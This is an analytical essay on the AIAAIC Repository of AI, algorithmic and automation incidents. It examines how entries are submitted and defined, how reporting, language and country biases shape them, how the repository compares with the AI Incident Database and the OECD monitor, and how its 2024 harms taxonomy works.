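# Limitations of the AIAAIC Repository as evidence of AI harm

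## What the AIAAIC Repository records and how it is used

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is a public record of events in which artificial intelligence, algorithms or automated systems did harm, threatened to do harm, or drew public criticism. Because it covers controversies as well as incidents, it includes systems that people objected to even where nobody can identify an injury. Charlie Pownall founded the repository in 2019, and volunteers support it. Researchers, journalists and policymakers cite it as evidence of harm caused by AI.

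The AIAAIC Repository started in June 2019 as a private, professional project on the risks AI poses to organisations' reputations, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, a page in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. It later became an open, public-interest resource, independent of government and industry. Its origin probably explains much of what it contains, since someone studying reputational risk has good reason to collect events that became public and little reason to look for harms that nobody noticed.

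By 2020 Pownall kept the list on a personal website under a shorter title, without the word "automation". *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) cites that page and introduced a separate database, the AI Incident Database (AIID). McGregor thanks Pownall in the acknowledgments for collecting incidents. The two databases have therefore shared a contributor almost from the start, so an event that appears in both was not necessarily recorded independently.

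The repository's current size is uncertain. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), which Pownall co-authored, reports more than 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives a somewhat lower total of 1,009 incidents and 411 issues for September 2024. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the repository as it stood on 8 September 2026, but reports only a combined total of 2,872 incidents from AIAAIC and the AIID. The researchers first merged records of the same event, so subtracting the AIID's count would not give AIAAIC's.

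### One entry, from report to publication

On 15 August 2023, My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, posted an image to the app's Stories feature. The image was two-toned and unintelligible, and some users took it for a photo of their own wall or ceiling. Snap, the app's maker, confirmed a software glitch and fixed it. Allmendinger and colleagues reproduce the text of the record of this incident, numbered X1109. The record numbers from the other two databases they used begin with different letters, which suggests this one came from AIAAIC.

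An event of this kind becomes eligible once there is a public source to cite. Anyone can then submit it through AIAAIC's web form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. The submitter must give a real name and an email address, describe the event, and state when it happened or escalated, where it began and where it spread. The form also requires the actual or potential impact, the organisations affected, the organisation that developed, operated or deployed the system, and the issue at stake, such as privacy, surveillance or accountability. The name of the system is optional, but the submitter must link to "high quality, trusted" coverage, which can be news, commentary, research, investigations or audits. Finding such coverage would have been easy for My AI, since news articles had described the users' confusion. A person harmed in private would struggle to complete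 the form if nothing had been published about the harm.

AIAAIC then reviews the submission against the criteria in its user guide. It is particularly interested in events that caused demonstrable harm, or where the actual or perceived opacity of a system or its governance helped cause a controversy or backlash. In the My AI case, the demonstrable harm was modest. Allmendinger and colleagues, applying their own codebook, labelled it psychological harm to a group of people, based on articles reporting that users were confused and even horrified.

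Each accepted event gets an identifier and a row in a public spreadsheet, with a link to a fuller page on AIAAIC's website. A paper in the *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024*, for example, cites entry AIAAIC1439, on OpenAI's scraping of YouTube to train its GPT-4 model. Anyone can copy and filter the spreadsheet. In July 2024, however, AIAAIC reserved the "impact data" for its premium members, according to the spreadsheet's front sheet, so readers of the free version had less information for judging how serious an event was.

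Jeremy Singer-Vine, whom beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative* quotes, lists the main columns as title, type, year, country, sector, operator and purpose, and adds that the repository also covers related systems and datasets. The fuller set of fields in Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, includes:

- the developer and the deployer (the organisation that put the system to use);
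- the system, its technology and its purpose;
- the news trigger, meaning the development that brought the matter to public attention;
- the issues, the harms, and the consequences and responses that followed.

The type field separates sudden incidents from continuing issues. The 2024 taxonomy sorts harms into nine broad types, and annotators mark each harm as actual or potential. AIAAIC gives dates only to the month or year. Allmendinger and colleagues tried to refine 929 of these imprecise dates by checking the cited news reports, and found the day for 528.

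The last sentence of the My AI text also adds something that the columns would not show. In April 2023, a test by a US organisation, verified by the Washington Post, found that the chatbot would answer messages from minors with inappropriate advice. The record therefore covers both a glitch that unsettled some users and a test result about child safety from four months earlier. It counts as one record, but a reader might well count two problems and would probably think the child safety problem more serious.

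### Two neighbouring databases

Much of the published criticism of incident records is about the AIID, and studies often combine AIAAIC with the AIID and a third source, so the differences between these sources matter.

Sean McGregor started the AIID with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. It is modelled on incident databases in aviation and cybersecurity, which engineers use to study past failures and avoid repeating them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says the AIID is mainly intended for product managers, risk officers and engineers, and argues that this invites an emphasis on technical causes. The public submits reports, and human editors group those about the same harmful event or episode into one incident, which also includes later lawsuits and investigations. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (April 2026) gives the AIID's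 size as 1,460 incidents.

AIAAIC similarly relies on public submissions and human review, but it is meant for a wider public and accepts legal dockets and research reports as well as media coverage. It also includes controversies. Abercrombie and colleagues concede that the two databases define harms differently and so produce inconsistent outputs.

The third source, the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), is an automated monitor of media discourse, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page. Software collects news events, and large language models sort them into incidents, in which an AI system led to harm; hazards, in which one could plausibly lead to harm; and unrelated stories. As of January 2025, AIM took no open submissions, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Automation makes it by far the largest of the three sources,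 and the April 2026 paper found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it. These counts depend heavily on how the records are classified. When Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's records for actual harm and a real contribution from AI, and merged duplicates, they were left with 6,129 incidents that the two human-edited databases did not cover.

### Who uses the repository

The OECD's catalogue lists researchers, teachers, NGOs, journalists, policymakers and industry experts as users of the repository. But the catalogue includes tools without vetting them, and its AIAAIC page has no worked example of use. Work on the 2024 taxonomy provides better evidence. Abercrombie and colleagues surveyed about 50 users by email, including people at Mozilla, University College London and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Those surveyed were members of the taxonomy's working group or had answered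 an earlier AIAAIC survey, so the results reflect committed users more than casual ones.

Abercrombie and colleagues document the repository's use in teaching most directly. Academics, professional associations and businesses use entries to explain to students, employees and suppliers what can go wrong. For journalism, they mostly describe potential uses, such as providing structured data to support an investigation or persuade an editor. Campaigning organisations, many of which cannot afford their own database, could use the taxonomy to keep better records of abuses.

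Researchers have used the entries to classify AI failures. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and colleagues used 283 reported incidents from AIAAIC to build a taxonomy of the ways AI systems fail to work. The method assumes that reported incidents reflect real harms well enough to test a framework on, despite reporting bias. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues state this assumption plainly in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025).

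More recent studies tend to combine AIAAIC with other sources in very unequal proportions. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 141 come from AIAAIC, 47 from the AIID and 1,143 from the OECD monitor, so its results mostly reflect the OECD's news collection. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checks a well-known ranking of security risks. AIAAIC supplies all 342 of its harm cases, alongside 6,297 entries from software vulnerability databases. The paper remarks that the vulnerability records read like engineering and the AIAAIC entries like journalism. Popchanovska and colleagues go furthest, treating their three sources as one corpus because all three document actual or potential harm, while acknowledging that the sources define harm and incident differently.

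In policy work, the repository serves as both a source and a precedent. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists it among a handful of existing databases and argues for a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Abercrombie and colleagues expect databases like AIAAIC to help officials set priorities for regulation and enforcement. This is a more demanding use than illustrating a lecture, because priorities depend on how much of each harm there is.

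### Three claims an entry or a total might support

People usually cite the repository to show that a certain kind of harm has happened, that it is common, or that it is growing. Each of these claims needs different evidence, but writers can shift from one to another within a paragraph.

One sound case is enough to show that a kind of harm has happened. The My AI record, with the articles behind it, is good evidence that a chatbot in a widely used app posted something its maker did not intend and that this disturbed some users. It is weaker evidence of harm to children, because the April 2023 test showed what the chatbot would tell a minor but did not identify a child who was harmed by following the advice. Even to support this least demanding claim, readers have to check the sources and distinguish actual from potential harm. Taxonomies mostly need only this kind of evidence, since one genuine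 example is enough to justify a category.

Claiming that a harm is common requires some idea of how many cases never became entries and a measure of exposure, meaning how many people used the system or were subject to it. AIAAIC's submission form has no question about either. A hundred entries about chatbots could mean that chatbots are dangerous or only that many people use them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues, in its discussion of the AIID and the OECD monitor, that because most harms go unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. Such a bound would be useful, but it is less clear whether AIAAIC's total provides one, because it includes continuing issues and harms that are only potential, which would have to be removed first.

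Abercrombie and colleagues write that a model of risk needs both the likelihood of an incident and the harm to expect from it. They offer their taxonomy for modelling the harm, and would estimate the likelihood from statistical measures of how well a system meets requirements for safety and trustworthiness.

The repository can support a claim that AI harm is growing only if it misses the same proportion of incidents every year. That requires press interest, submissions and the editors' time to hold steady, and AI use not to have expanded. NASA runs a voluntary system to which pilots and others report aviation safety problems, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA says these reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. The OECD has found a similar problem in its own news data, where AI incidents have recently received more media attention while shrinking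 as a share of all news about AI.

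## Which events reach the repository: media reports, language and country

The proportion of harms that AIAAIC misses could vary by year or country, depending on how an event gets from the person it hurts to the spreadsheet. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes this path as a funnel with six filters, all of which an event must pass to become an entry: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The paper works with the AIID and the OECD monitor, and nobody has measured the filters for AIAAIC. But most of the argument also applies to AIAAIC, because it too depends on published sources.

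The paper sketches two cases. In one, a chatbot in the US produces something shocking, the output goes viral and the company issues a statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. The second probably does more damage but is much less likely to become an entry in the repository.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

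A harm can be detected only if it has occurred and somebody could notice it. The chatbot's user reads the output on a screen. A loan applicant sees one refusal, which looks the same whether or not the model is fair. Any unfair pattern appears only when somebody compares many applicants by postcode, and usually only the lender has the data to do that. Harm from chatbots can also go undetected. The paper rates harmful replies in private conversations about suicide as unlikely to enter incident databases unless someone comes to physical harm, whereas the viral chatbot's output could be detected because it was public.

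Next, somebody has to attribute the harm to an AI failure. The chatbot's output appears under the product's name, but the loan applicant may blame a low income or an unfriendly clerk. Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023) interviewed Pownall and people from three other databases for *When Artificial Intelligence Fails*. They point out that lay people may not realise that a problem exists or that AI is behind it. AIAAIC makes this step slightly easier because it accepts entries about any algorithm or automated system. Somebody still has to suspect the software, but they don't have to establish that the scoring model uses machine learning.

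The harm must then leave a lasting record. A screenshot takes a second to make, and nobody can withdraw it once it spreads. But the lender keeps the evidence about the credit model in its own files, and in the paper's example it eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

Disclosure means the record reaches someone who will report it. The chatbot's users do this themselves, which gives the company a reason to comment, but the lender has good reason to keep quiet. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that without legislation and reporting standards, developers and deployers have little incentive to admit problems that could cause them legal trouble or damage their reputations. They also say companies' complaint systems are often hard to find, cumbersome and slow.

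Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents from AIAAIC, the AIID and the OECD monitor with the involved companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their filings. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Someone searching these filings for diffuse harms would therefore find very little, although a company may apologise in public for something it leaves out of a document for investors.

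Reports to regulators may not fill the gap either. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, but these go to national authorities, which have no duty to publish them. Court cases are more public, and *A pragmatic classification framework* gives algorithmic bias cases that reach litigation a moderate chance of inclusion, but in its postcode example no claimant can afford to sue.

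Capture is the first filter that a database's editors control. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, AIAAIC finds its material through Google Alerts, RSS feeds, newsletters, websites and the public submission form. An event also needs coverage in high-quality mainstream media, such as Reuters or the Financial Times, and coverage in the technical press alone is not enough. The viral chatbot would meet this condition within a day or so. AIAAIC could easily miss the credit model, even if a local newspaper exposed it. Alerts find only the words and languages they are set to find, and an editor in the UK would have to judge whether an unfamiliar foreign newspaper is trustworthy.

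Finally, the event has to fit the database's scope. AIAAIC's scope is broad enough that both cases would probably qualify, although people disagree about what should count as an incident. Scope is therefore the repository's least restrictive filter, but the credit model is filtered out before this stage.

The paper argues that biases at the different stages multiply. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one event has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters, given that it has passed those before, and another has a 50% chance. The first event has about a 53% chance of being included (0.9 to the sixth power), and the second has about a 1.6% chance. The first is less than twice as likely to pass any single filter, but 34 times as likely to become an entry. Removing one filter, for example by having AIAAIC's editors read every newspaper in the world without missing a report, would raise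 the second event's chance only to about 3%.

### AIAAIC's answer: a wider range of sources

AIAAIC can reply that it also draws on legal dockets and research, and that its estimated 10,000 or more reports come "from all around the globe", as Abercrombie and colleagues put it. This defence is reasonable because dockets and research can uncover harms that newspapers tend to miss. A docket, the official list of documents in a lawsuit, can reveal a discrimination claim that no journalist has noticed. An academic audit of lending decisions could find that they vary by postcode even if no applicant has complained.

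The figure of 10,000 reports, however, does not show how many came from courts or universities, or what languages they were in. Rodrigues and colleagues counted more than 8,100 reports for almost 1,200 entries in November 2023, or nearly seven per entry, and the later estimate gives a similar ratio. Additional reports on the same event make its entry more reliable but do not add events to the repository.

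This defence is also in some tension with the requirement of mainstream coverage. If the editors apply that requirement strictly, a docket or an audit can only add detail to a story that a newspaper has already reported. AIAAIC's submission form seems less strict, since it also counts research and audits as coverage. Rodrigues and colleagues drew on interviews from 2021 and later updates, so the practice may have changed. A count of entries with no news source would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published one.

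### What the country counts show

The best available figures on geography come from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, which counted 905 AIAAIC incidents on 5 May 2024. The table lists the seven most frequent values in the country field. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides each country's approximate 2024 population by its number of entries.

| Value in the country field | Entries | Share of 905 | People per entry |
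|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 424 | 46.9% | 0.8 million |
| UK | 59 | 6.5% | 1.2 million |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 27 million |
| USA; Global | 26 | 2.9% | – |
| Global | 21 | 2.3% | – |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 69 million |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 2.3 million |

Language bias could explain why the US is far ahead and the UK is second, but it does not easily explain China's position. China has two and a half times as many entries as India, although India has a large English-language press and China does not. One possible reason is that English-language journalists treat Chinese surveillance and Chinese technology companies as a major story. Chinese companies also operate abroad, so their systems can cause trouble in places where English-speaking reporters will notice. Or China may have used more of the kinds of AI that attract criticism. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish between these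 explanations.

The field is also ambiguous because it combines an event's geographic origin with its main extent, and the submission form covers both in a single question. An entry about a Chinese app that upset parents in Europe could therefore count towards China, European countries or both. Entries about American products do not always count towards the US. In the paper, filtering the repository for 2024 incidents marked "Global" returned results that included entries on Adobe's Firefly, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Counting by the developer's home country would probably put the US share above 46.9%, while counting by where people suffered the harm might put it lower.

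A large American share of entries does not prove bias, because many of the biggest AI companies are American, and Americans may well use or encounter more AI than most people do. The last column of the table gives a rough check. Relative to population, the UK is not far behind the US, so population size explains much of the gap between them. The gap between the UK and India is far harder to explain by population. For that gap to reflect a difference in harm, Indians would have to encounter harmful AI nearly sixty times less often per person than people in the UK. This seems unlikely, and a better explanation is that harms in India are less likely to be included. AIAAIC may also pick up more UK harms because its team works there.

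These counts are two and a half years old and probably leave out the continuing issues that AIAAIC records separately, which may be distributed differently across countries.

### Submitters and newspapers

A more direct test would look at who submits the entries and which publications the entries cite. AIAAIC's submission form collects both, but in May 2024 its public data had no field for either, and AIAAIC keeps contributors' details confidential. To measure how much the repository depends on particular newspapers or on the English language, a researcher would have to open each entry's page and count the links. The data also lack a field for harmed parties, which the AIID has, so it is difficult to check whether people with money and a public voice appear more often than others.

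The AIID does publish this information, so the figures critics tend to cite describe the AIID. As of May 2024, four named individuals had submitted about half of its 657 incidents, and AIAAIC itself had submitted 25. Its most common source was the Guardian, with 143 reports, followed by the Verge with 95 and the New York Times with 94. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that the top submitters are or were AIID editors, which makes the concentration of submitters less alarming because submitting incidents was part of their job. Even so, what they read inevitably shapes the collection.

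Editorial decisions can also affect which languages a database covers. According to *Multilingual Incident Reporting*, all reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) were in English until its editors began to index other languages and translate reports by machine. Many early reports came from a research assistant who searched Google and opened the promising links on the first three pages of results. The editors therefore advise readers to treat the database as representative of "public incidents", not of everything that has gone wrong in the industry. The same advice seems sensible for AIAAIC, but it would be a mistake to apply the AIID's percentages to AIAAIC.

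### Under-recorded regions and sectors

Africa is probably the clearest case of an under-recorded region. It has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population, but Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, found that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% in the AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. There is no equivalent figure for AIAAIC, but no African country was among its seven most frequent country values in May 2024, so none can have been the only country listed in more than 18 entries.

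Iradukunda attributes this to how few organisations in Africa monitor AI harms and how many of those harms never become public, rather than to the databases. The AIID's editors scan African news and fact-checking services, which may be why its African share is three times that of the automated OECD monitor. (The monitor is much larger, so it could still hold more African records.) Most of the African incidents in the databases involve deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda suggests that these harms dominate because they are easier to discover than diffuse harms or harms inside less visible institutions, which fits the six filters well.

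Iradukunda cites research that found AI models tend to behave less safely in languages with little training data, many of them spoken in Africa. If so, the communities whose harms are least likely to enter the repository may also suffer more harm per hour of AI use. A researcher could not correct for this by scaling up each country's count in proportion to its press coverage, because the true rates of harm would also differ.

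The spread across sectors is also uneven. Of the 905 AIAAIC incidents, 193 (21.3%) belonged to media, entertainment, sports and the arts, 86 to the automotive sector and 75 to politics. Banking and financial services, where the postcode model would belong, had 40 (4.4%). Healthcare is not among the top seven sectors. These figures may partly reflect where AI does harm and partly which harms get reported. A car crash is visible and often leads to an official investigation, while a faulty credit decision produces only a form letter. Journalists and celebrities, who work in the sector with the most entries, can also get their complaints published more easily than most people.

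### What journalists choose to cover

Even where the press reports on AI, it emphasises different risks in different countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyses 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model identified the articles that described negative effects of AI and sorted these effects into categories of risk. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, which include effects on jobs, were the most common category overall, but they made up a much smaller share in Indian and Israeli outlets than in those of the other four countries. Risks from the way people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, received less attention.

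Coverage in the US also differed by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental risks. An editor who relied mainly on one group would collect a different mix of harms from an editor who relied on the other, even if both applied the same criteria carefully. Uneven coverage can therefore distort the kinds of harm in a database as well as their geographic distribution. If half the entries come from one country, the concerns of that country's press will weigh heavily in any ranking of harms.

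It is unclear how far these findings apply to AIAAIC. Allaham and colleagues studied English-language news articles, not database entries, so they could not compare English-language coverage with coverage in other languages. They chose their search terms partly from the New York Times and partly from articles in the AIID, which may have favoured stories that resemble American ones. They could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, often because of paywalls. The Financial Times, which AIAAIC names as an example outlet in its criteria, is mostly behind a paywall. But they found differences between outlets writing in the same language about the same technology, and coverage in other languages could easily vary more.

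Allmendinger and colleagues list the same problem among their study's limits, writing that incident databases depend on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the study's 1,901 incidents. That share does not fairly represent the databases as a whole, because the study could match only companies that file with the US regulator. Of the 9,001 incidents it started with, 6,771 involved no such company. The researchers warn that filings by companies with less media coverage may miss a type of risk at a different rate.

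### What a media report can tell about an event

Media coverage determines what an entry contains as well as whether it exists. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 related reports, and accepts the criticism that such reports seldom give engineers enough technical detail to avoid repeating a mistake. In aviation, specialist teams investigate accidents and publish their findings. AI has no general equivalent, so editors rely on what journalists can learn from outside. Public bodies did investigate the first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving car, and the researcher Macrae was able to identify 24 sources of risk behind the crash only because they released their reports.

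The AIID's editors have tried to get more detail by inviting developers and deployers to respond, but only 5.8% of new incidents since the scheme began have a response. A plan to have experts suggest likely technical causes had produced no labels by the time of the study.

According to the study, a newspaper article may be poor evidence of why a model failed, but it is good evidence of who objected, who apologised and whether a legislator took an interest. Its analysis of such responses in the AIID found that large technology companies that had both built and deployed a system often gave little or no formal response, even when they were known to be responsible. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, prompted the strongest demands for new laws. The analysis also found tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users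 did.

This argument is good and may apply even better to AIAAIC than to the AIID, since AIAAIC sets out to record controversies. The paper describes the AIID's core data as representative of both databases, but it analysed only the AIID, so its results still need checking on AIAAIC's entries. The paper also acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects the statistics, which is partly why it compares similar incidents.

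They also find it informative when an incident that should have caused an outcry did not. Readers can notice this only for incidents that somebody reported. They can see that nobody apologised for a chatbot's output because the repository has an entry about it, but they cannot learn that the people in the penalised postcodes got no apology either, because no entry describes what happened to them.

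## How AIAAIC defines and classifies incidents and harms

AIAAIC's editors must decide whether each event that reaches them was an incident and what harm it did. Other organisations define an incident differently, so they would often reach other decisions.

### Three definitions of an incident

AIAAIC's definition of an incident, as quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, covers a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that starts with a sudden event, or "trigger", and becomes public. The definition doesn't mention harm to people, so a company whose chatbot embarrasses it has arguably had an incident even if no user is worse off. Because an incident must be public, a lender whose credit model penalises certain postcodes has no incident in AIAAIC's sense until this becomes public, even if it has turned down many applicants.

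The AIID's definition requires harm but not publicity, although its editors also work from public sources. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. For a near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the damage. An event in which a robot moves dangerously counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

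In 2023 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. Its May 2024 definition, which appears in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, adds disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to communities, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The AI system may lead to the harm directly or indirectly.

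AIAAIC and the AIID define "issue" differently. In AIAAIC, an issue is a continuing concern, which may already have hurt many people. In the AIID, it is a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected, which is closer to an OECD hazard. A researcher who merged the two databases and dropped all the "issues" as hypothetical would discard real harms recorded in AIAAIC.

### Six entries under the three definitions

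Avinash Agarwal, an official in India's Ministry of Communications, and Manisha Nene, of the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune, wrote the paper that quotes AIAAIC's definition. They doubted that three of the six entries in their filtered list, all from 2024 and marked "Global", were AI incidents. Two were about training data. Adobe had trained its image generator Firefly on competitors' images, and OpenAI had scraped YouTube to train GPT-4. Agarwal and Nene thought these raised questions of ethics and possibly copyright, so whether they were AI incidents would depend on the definition. The third was about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. Agarwal and Nene attributed this to the ethics of the papers' authors and to the journals' screening, and decided it did not meet the OECD's definition.

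The table applies each definition to all six entries. The verdicts are interpretations based on the published rules and the entries' headlines. The organisations did not make these verdicts, and the details of a case could change them.

| Entry | AIAAIC | AIID, 2026 guide | OECD, 2023 | OECD, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe's training images | Doubtful, unless the news was the trigger | No | Probably not | Yes, if Adobe broke the law |
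| OpenAI's use of YouTube | Doubtful, unless the news was the trigger | No | Probably not | Yes, if OpenAI broke the law |
| Journal papers with AI introductions | Doubtful | Arguable | No | Probably not |
| Leonardo AI's sexual images of celebrities | Probably | Yes, if people circulated them | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot's fake Putin comments on Navalny's death | Probably | Only if the comments had consequences | Unclear | Perhaps a hazard |
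| ChatGPT's spell of gibberish | Yes | No, without further harm | Probably not | Probably not |

The OECD's later definition explicitly covers intellectual property and the development of AI systems, so the classification of the two training cases now depends on whether Adobe and OpenAI broke the law, which a reader cannot determine from a headline. Agarwal and Nene used the 2023 definition for their counts, which they took on 5 May 2024, the month the new one appeared. The later definition barely strengthens the case for counting the journal papers, because it is hard to name a law that the journals broke or a community that they harmed.

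The AIID would exclude both training cases for another reason. Under its guide for editors, collecting data to train AI is not an incident by itself, because the AI system has to help cause the harm.

Two entries that Agarwal and Nene did not question look weaker under the AIID's rules than under AIAAIC's. ChatGPT's gibberish was sudden, public and disruptive, so it fits AIAAIC's definition better than any of the others. But the AIID's guide excludes degraded performance unless it has serious effects, and doesn't count a chatbot's false answer as an incident merely because it is false. Only the Leonardo AI entry has a good case for inclusion under every definition.

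These six entries can't be used to estimate what share of AIAAIC's entries are doubtful. They came from a filter, not a random draw, and "Global" entries may well include an unusual number of disputes about large companies' products. Even in a random sample, three doubtful cases out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene later objected to two more entries, one about smog from gas turbines at a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI and one about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre in India. They argue that no AI application produced the smog or the waste. This is a reasonable objection if an AI incident means that an AI system did something wrong. But the turbines power computers that develop and run AI, and both the OECD's definition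 and AIAAIC's own account of environmental harm include indirect damage, so the smog entry is at least consistent with AIAAIC's rules. Someone studying how AI systems fail should probably remove both entries, while someone studying the harms of the AI industry would want to keep them.

### Totals that count different things

The same uncertainty about what to count affects the repository's published totals. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, reported more than 850 "examples". Rodrigues and colleagues counted almost 1,200 entries in November 2023, and Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents in May 2024. These totals rise by about 40% and then fall by about a quarter. The fall is more likely to have occurred because the 2024 figure leaves out issues than because the repository lost entries.

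The September 2024 count lists 1,009 incidents and 411 issues separately. Incidents had risen by about 11%, from 905 in May. Comparing the May incidents with the combined September total of 1,420 would show a 57% rise, mostly because the combined total includes issues.

Abercrombie and colleagues, writing in the same year, give a total of "1,500+" incidents and issues, at least 80 more than the September count. Neither paper explains the difference. AIAAIC's identifiers go up to at least 1724, the number of the xAI entry. Some numbers may belong to entries that the editors later merged or removed, or to records of systems and datasets, so the highest identifier isn't a reliable count. To be useful, a total from the repository needs a date and a statement of which types of entry it includes.

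### What the records left out

In 2024, someone who had settled on a set of incidents would still have struggled to judge how serious they were. AIAAIC had no field for harmed parties, and Agarwal and Nene found that neither it nor the AIID had fields for severity, the cause of the incident or the software version. An entry about a face recognition error could therefore refer to a few minutes' delay at a gate or several nights in jail, and a reader would have had to open the linked articles to find out which.

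AIAAIC recorded external harms to individuals, society and the environment, and internal harms to the organisation involved, which could be strategic or reputational, operational, financial, or legal. The internal categories make sense for a project that began as a study of reputational risk, but a company's legal costs are a poor guide to what happened to its customers. The harm columns were still an improvement on 2022, when Turri and Dzombak's comparison of database fields showed that AIAAIC had none for the causes or impact of harm.

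Only premium members could open these columns. AIAAIC described this access as free in its public spreadsheet, so readers may have had to join but not pay. Agarwal and Nene reported the same restriction in January 2025, but it is unclear whether it still applies. Popchanovska and colleagues list harms among the AIAAIC fields in their 2026 study, so some researchers can evidently obtain the data, perhaps as members.

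Outsiders have partly filled the gap in severity data for the AIID. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate each AIID incident in 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic, but it does not rate AIAAIC's entries. Its "negligible" rating also covers incidents for which nobody reported any harm of that type.

### The harms taxonomy

AIAAIC's main response to these problems is the taxonomy that Abercrombie and colleagues published in 2024. More than 25 volunteers had worked on it since June 2023, partly because AIAAIC's existing classification was making the repository hard to manage. The taxonomy defines harm as damage to third parties that results from the use of an AI, algorithmic or automated system, and sorts it into nine types:

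- autonomy, which includes control over one's identity and creative work
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

These types are divided into 69 specific harms. Physical harm, for example, includes bodily injury, loss of life, deteriorating health and damage to property. Annotators can choose as many specific harms as they think apply, and the categories overlap on purpose. A system that makes many people ill could cause both a deterioration in personal health, a physical harm, and damage to public health, a societal harm. Counts of harms by type will therefore add up to more than the number of entries.

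All three entries that Agarwal and Nene doubted fit the taxonomy easily. Adobe's and OpenAI's training data would fall under loss of intellectual property, which is an autonomy harm. The journal papers could count as cheating or as a breach of ethics, values or norms. This last category includes violations that are only "perceived", so almost any public controversy about AI involves at least one harm. The taxonomy can make it much clearer what people objected to, but editors cannot use it to decide which events to leave out.

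The distinction between actual and potential harm is more useful for that purpose. A harm is actual if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. In the My AI case, the users' distress would count as actual harm, and the chatbot's bad advice to minors would count only as potential harm.

The rule is easy to apply, but it makes the label depend on how journalists word their reports. If a reporter says only that an algorithm may have caused families to lose benefits, annotators should mark the loss as potential, even if the families did lose the money. The OECD monitor has a similar weakness. Its language models classify each article about an event separately, and the event gets the most common label, so two articles that describe a hazard can override one that describes an incident.

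AIAAIC has since distinguished harms from risks more clearly. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) treats harms as damage or loss that has already happened and risks as negative effects still to come. It criticises industry and academic taxonomies for confusing the two, citing a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. Under these definitions, the "potential harms" in AIAAIC's 2024 taxonomy are risks, and an analyst counting harms should exclude them.

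### How far annotators agree

Different people also need to be able to apply a taxonomy consistently. If two careful annotators label the same entry differently, a ranking of harms may depend on who did the labelling. Abercrombie and colleagues tested this in nine rounds between February and April 2024. Members of the working group made more than 1,000 individual annotations of 39 incidents from the repository, compared their answers and revised the definitions that had caused disagreement.

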